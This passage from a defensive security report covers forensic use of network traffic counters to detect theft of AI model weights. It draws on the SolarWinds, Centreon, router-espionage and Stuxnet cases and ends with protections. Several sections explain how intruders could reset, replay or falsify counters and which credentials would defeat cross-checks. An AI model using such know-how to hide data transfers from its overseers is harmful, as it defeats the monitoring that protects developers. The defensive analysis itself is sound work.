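The monitoring server normally stamps each reading with its own clock, so a clock error shifts all of its readings together. This becomes a problem when an investigator compares two servers. If the server that monitors the network is three minutes slow and the one that monitors storage is correct, the weights can seem to have been sent over the network before they were read from storage. Lakhina and colleagues grouped their data into ten-minute periods partly to avoid such mismatches, but periods that long would not show the order of the steps in a 40-second copy.

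Time zones cause the same confusion on a larger scale. RRDtool counts time in seconds from the start of 1970 in UTC. Britain was still on summer time on 28 October 2023, so 1:30 a.m. in London was 00:30 UTC. If the transfer had taken place an hour and a half earlier, at midnight in London, it would have appeared under 27 October in a daily archive.

### What to save first

The most fragile evidence is often on the devices themselves, because staff cleaning up after an intrusion restart and wipe machines, which destroys the running totals. Before they do, somebody should record each counter's current value and the device's uptime. The counter covers everything since the last start, even if the monitoring database deleted its readings months ago. If an idle machine has sent 1.1 TB over 200 days of uptime, investigators have good reason to examine it, although the total doesn't show when the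 data was sent.

The investigator should copy the RRDtool files next, because every new reading overwrites an old one. In the small file described above, the five-minute readings last only two days. Copying a file takes seconds. The copy should stay in the original format, since RRDtool does not guarantee correct data when someone uses an old file to build a new one with different time steps.

The most urgent task on a Prometheus server is to lengthen the retention period, and raise the size limit if there is one, to stop the daily deletions. The Prometheus documentation recommends making backups with the snapshot function, because an ordinary copy of the files may miss about the last two hours. Snapshots require an administrative interface that is off by default, so staff may have to restart the server to turn it on. The whole data directory is also worth copying promptly, because Prometheus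 at first only marks readings as deleted when somebody deletes them through that interface, and the copy may still contain them.

Readings are hard to interpret without the polling interval, heartbeat and counter type, so the investigator also needs those settings, along with the scheduler's list of job starts and the backup times. Someone should also compare the monitoring server's clock with a reliable one and record the difference before anybody corrects the clock.

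## Intrusions that reached the monitoring system itself

Routine deletion and restarts destroy many readings, and an intruder can deliberately interfere with the rest. The case for using performance data as evidence depends partly on the assumption that intruders rarely think to do this. Official reports give that assumption some support, but they describe three kinds of interference, only one of which changes the readings.

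| Interference | What the intruder does | What the saved readings look like later |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the monitoring system | Uses the monitoring server to reach the machines it watches | Complete and correct |
| Switching monitoring off | Stops a device from sending logs or answering the monitoring server | A gap, though the next running total includes the missing bytes if the device did not restart |
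| Falsifying the numbers | Makes a device report a false total, or changes saved totals | Ordinary, unless somebody compares them with another counter |

A report that an intruder "compromised" a monitoring system may mean only that the intruder got in, without altering the readings. The readings are then still good evidence, but they may also have helped the intruder, because anybody who can see the traffic graphs knows which ports are busy enough to hide the copying of weights.

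### SolarWinds Orion in 2020

Orion, network management software from the American company SolarWinds, collects performance data from an organisation's machines and manages their settings. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector* (2020), by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes how an intruder used Orion to enter government agencies and companies, starting in March 2020 or earlier. The US government attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

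The attack worked in stages:

1. The intruder slipped a malicious version of one component into SolarWinds' own software production, so the file carried the company's genuine digital signature.
2. Customers installed it as part of Orion.
3. The component contacted an outside address, using traffic that imitated SolarWinds' normal protocol.
4. For some victims, the reply directed it to other servers, through which the intruder could send commands.

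Orion was a valuable target because administrators commonly give it very wide access so that it can monitor the whole network. According to CISA, the intruder's initial aim seems to have been to collect information, including email.

CISA says the intruder avoided detection by disguising its communications, renting servers in the victim's own country and forging login tokens. It does not mention performance readings. Its recovery advice also suggests little concern about them. An organisation where the intruder had only installed the component could rebuild its Orion server and restore the old database once it had changed every password the server had used, including those for SNMP. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told victims to audit the device configurations stored on the server.

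This does not show that the readings were intact. The permission to restore the database covered only networks with no sign of further activity. For other networks, CISA advised organisations to assume that the intruder had compromised the whole environment, and warned that they might have to rebuild all of it. An investigator would want a copy of the readings before any rebuild.

CISA also put networks in its most serious category when their Orion servers had been contacting the intruder's address and then stopped before 14 December 2020, although nobody on the victim's side had blocked them. An unexplained gap in performance readings deserves similar suspicion.

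### Centreon from 2017 to 2020

Centreon is French software that monitors applications, networks and computers. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI investigated intrusions through Centreon servers that lasted from late 2017 until 2020. Most of the victims were technology providers, especially web hosting companies. *Sandworm intrusion set campaign targeting Centreon systems* (2021), from the agency's incident response team, CERT-FR, doesn't establish how the intruder first got in. The servers ran outdated versions of Centreon, and several were open to the internet.

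ANSSI found two hidden tools on the monitoring servers. One ran inside the web server and let the intruder browse and edit files, open databases and copy their contents. The other fetched instructions from a remote server and carried them out. A third, much smaller program ran a script with full administrator rights, and the web server's account could edit that script.

The intruder could therefore probably have changed saved readings, but CERT-FR describes no such change. Its table of the intruder's techniques has only two entries for avoiding detection, and both concern encryption that concealed the intruder's own tools. ANSSI also found log entries showing that one of the intruder's scripts had run daily from November 2017 to February 2018, so the intruder didn't remove every trace.

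When the intruder edited a file through the web server tool, the tool kept the file's old modification date by default, so an unchanged date on a monitoring database doesn't prove that its contents are unchanged. A second copy on another machine is much better evidence.

CERT-FR calls monitoring systems a "prime target" for intruders who want to move to other machines, because these systems have to connect to so much of the network. Orion was attractive for the same reason. In both cases, the intruders apparently wanted that access more than the monitoring data.

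### Routers and their logs in 2025

*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage* (NSA, 2025) is a joint advisory from the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in 12 other countries. According to CISA (2025), it was released on 27 August and draws on investigations in several countries up to July 2025. The intruders mainly targeted the routers of large telecommunications companies, in a campaign that overlaps with the one security companies call Salt Typhoon.

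The intruders used SNMP to list the devices on a network, run commands, and change the settings of other devices that accepted the same SNMP password. Many of the compromised devices had well-known passwords such as "public" and "private". Using SNMP in these ways doesn't reset byte counters, because the standard makes port counters read-only, but changing a device's settings can stop it from reporting at all.

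According to NSA, they interfered with logs more directly by deleting entries, switching logging off and stopping devices from sending their logs to central servers. On some Cisco devices they worked inside a container, a separate small operating system on the router. The router's ordinary log, called syslog, does not record activity there. The advisory tells owners of these devices "do not rely on device syslog alone" and recommends combining it with records of administrators' commands, the container's own logs and traffic data collected on other machines.

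The intruders hid stolen data by sending it through points that already carried heavy traffic, such as gateways shared by many users. The byte totals there would still have included the stolen data, but it would have been hard to distinguish from the other traffic. The advisory does not list false byte counts among the ways the intruders avoided detection.

The intruders also entered network management systems. They reached other devices through the accounts of automation software, including programs that archive router settings, and sometimes used the victim's own monitoring tools to follow configuration changes. This suggests that someone stealing model weights from an AI developer might learn about an investigation through the same monitoring tools the staff use.

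### Stuxnet's false readings

Stuxnet, a computer worm built to sabotage industrial equipment, is the clearest public example of falsified readings. One of its targets was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The security company Symantec, which analysed the worm, calls it the first software threat used as a cyber-weapon.

Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes an early version that closed the valves feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges. The code recorded the system's normal readings before the attack and replayed them during it, so operators did not know that anything was wrong. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) also describes hiding the changes from operators as part of the worm's final goal. Langner (2011), an expert on industrial control systems, reports that the false data also reached the plant's legitimate control program. He published this finding in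 November 2010, and Symantec confirmed it the following February.

These accounts concern live readings. A database that saved such readings would have filled with false values even though nobody had edited it, so protecting the database does not help when the readings are falsified at the source.

Replaying old values would work less well on a byte counter, because its running total only grows, while a valve position or pressure reading often returns to an earlier value. A replayed total would be lower than the latest reading, and monitoring software would treat the drop as a restart.

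### Why public reports contain so few false readings

The descriptions of how intruders hid in the Orion, Centreon and router cases do not mention altered performance data. But three campaigns are too few to establish how often intruders alter it, and the public record is biased. Well-falsified readings would produce an ordinary graph, and investigators who didn't compare it with another counter would have nothing to report.

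The router intruders may also have had no need to change the byte counts. Stuxnet had to deceive operators because they would have intervened if they had seen the valves close. Stealing a copy of model weights leaves the model working, and ordinary traffic often hides the transfer. Nobody knows whether the router intruders considered changing the counts, but they had less reason to once their data was travelling with everybody else's.

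Past cases probably understate the risk that an intruder will falsify counters at a developer that uses them for security. A capable thief would expect somebody to be watching the traffic totals at Anthropic, for example, because the company has announced its bandwidth controls.

### Clearing the display and resetting the counter

An administrator can see a port's total by logging in to the device, while a monitoring server requests it through SNMP. According to Cisco, someone with an administrator's password can reset the totals displayed after login, but can reset an SNMP counter only by reloading the device. A manual for Dell's C9000 series switches likewise says that the command for clearing the displayed counters does not clear the ones that SNMP programs collect.

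Investigators can check the two totals against each other. On Cisco's example router, SNMP gave 765,470,674 bytes sent for one port and the login screen gave 765,450,524. The difference is 0.003 per cent, which a little traffic between the two requests would explain. If somebody had just cleared the login screen's total, it would have shown almost nothing while SNMP still gave 765 MB. Cisco's login screen also shows how long ago somebody last cleared the total.

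A mismatch in the opposite direction, where the SNMP figure is lower than the displayed total, can be innocent. Cisco says that if staff switch on SNMP after the device has started, the SNMP counters begin at zero and do not pick up the displayed totals.

Documentation can also be wrong about a particular device. In a mailing list message from August 2002 or earlier, the network engineer Doering reported that resetting one interface on a Cisco 7206 router set several 64-bit SNMP counters to zero, which he thought violated the SNMP standard. The 32-bit counters kept their values, so comparing the two would have revealed the reset. The report is old and covers one software release, but a developer that plans to rely on its counters could easily test its own equipment for the same problem.

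### Why a false total is hard to keep consistent

Deleting one line from a login log usually doesn't make the other lines look suspicious. Changing a byte count consistently is harder because the same bytes are also counted in other totals.

Consider a monitoring database that saves running totals, as Prometheus does. A thief copies 1.05 TB through a ten-gigabit port and later removes those bytes from the saved readings for that period. The device still holds the true total. The next unaltered reading therefore jumps by 1.05 TB, and over five minutes that would be

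1.05 TB × 8 bits per byte / 300 seconds = 28 gigabits per second,

nearly three times what the port can carry. RRDtool is weaker in this respect because it saves rates, so a false hour does not affect later rows. Its hourly and daily averages should still agree with each other.

The other end of the cable gives a further check. If a sending port reports O bytes and the receiving port reports I bytes, the two should be nearly equal. Suppose that the monitoring server always reads the receiving port a little after the sending port, by up to δ seconds, and that the link carries at most r bytes per second. If no packets are lost,

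|O − I| ≤ r × δ.

On a ten-gigabit link, if the two ports are read up to ten seconds apart, timing can cause a mismatch of at most 1.25 GB/s × 10 s = 12.5 GB. This limit is the same whether the comparison covers an hour or a year, because both ports keep running totals and the timing errors don't accumulate. A thief who removes 1.05 TB from one port's total creates a mismatch 84 times as large.

Ordinary variation in traffic doesn't affect this comparison. Where hundreds of servers load the same model every day, a thief is therefore safer leaving the counters alone, because altering one would create an obvious contradiction when the copy by itself would have gone unseen.

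On a real link, the byte counts at the two ends can differ for ordinary reasons. Lost packets slowly widen the gap. A ten-gigabit link running at full speed for 30 days carries 3.24 PB, and losing one packet in 100,000 would create a gap of about 32 GB. Devices may also count headers differently. On ATM, an older kind of network link, Cisco's counters leave out the five-byte header on each 48 bytes of data. If the device at the other end included the headers, the two totals would always differ by about 10 per cent. An investigator has to learn the usual gap on each link and look for a change in it.

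### When one account controls every counter

The comparison works only if the thief can't alter the readings at both ends. Suppose stolen weights leave a storage server, cross three switches and reach the internet provider. Eight port counters record the traffic: one on the server, two on each switch and one at the provider. If the same administrator's password opens the server and all three switches, a thief who has it can alter seven of the eight counters. Agreement among those seven is then little better evidence than a single reading.

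That password may also open the monitoring server and its database, which would let a thief tamper with the readings at their source and in storage. This can happen with a product like Orion, which both collected the performance data and managed the devices that produced it.

Replacing a device's own software is the most thorough attack, because the device could then report any total. The NSA advises owners to check the software on their routers, both on disk and in memory, against hashes from the manufacturer.

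Judging by these cases, monitoring servers also tend to get less protection than security logs. The Centreon servers were out of date, and some of the routers still had easily guessed SNMP passwords. Installation guides for DeepSeek's storage system leave the monitoring database's password in plain text. Engineers usually see these systems as tools for finding faults, so they have less reason to plan for someone destroying the data.

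Of the traffic counters, the one at the internet provider is the hardest for a thief to reach. When a ransomware gang attacked the British Library and destroyed many of its servers, the useful traffic record came from Jisc, the library's internet provider.

### Protecting the readings

Official advice on router and monitoring security mostly aims to keep intruders out, but much of it also protects the performance data. The three main defences have different weaknesses.

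| Defence | What it prevents or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | One stolen password giving control of the devices and the saved readings | A thief who steals several passwords |
| Append-only copies | Changes to readings after the system has saved them | False totals that the device reported in the first place |
| Comparison along a path | A false total at one point | False totals at every point that the developer controls |

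NSA recommends managing devices over a separate network that allows outbound connections only to approved servers. It also recommends SNMP version 3, which can authenticate and encrypt requests, and read-only access for ordinary monitoring. CISA told organizations using Orion to give each account only the rights it needed. A developer could go further by preventing the people who run the switches from deleting readings, and the people who run the database from logging in to the switches.

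An append-only store accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones before a set date. The NSA recommends keeping logs in a central store of this kind. Performance readings taken every five minutes from 10,000 ports would need only about 2.1 GB a year.

The officially recommended retention periods for logs would be too short for readings meant to expose a theft. CISA recommended that Orion's owners keep logs for at least 180 days. On 13 December 2020, when CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion, 180 days of logs would have gone back only to mid-June, but the intrusions had begun by March. CERT-FR advised keeping web server logs for at least a year, after a campaign that had lasted more than two years. A developer's port readings would take up 2.1 GB a year, so it could keep them for a decade.

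A short program can make this comparison daily by subtracting the total at one end of each link from the total at the other. It doesn't have to catch a change immediately, because the mismatch remains until one of the devices restarts. The program needs a count from outside the developer's control, such as an export from the internet provider.
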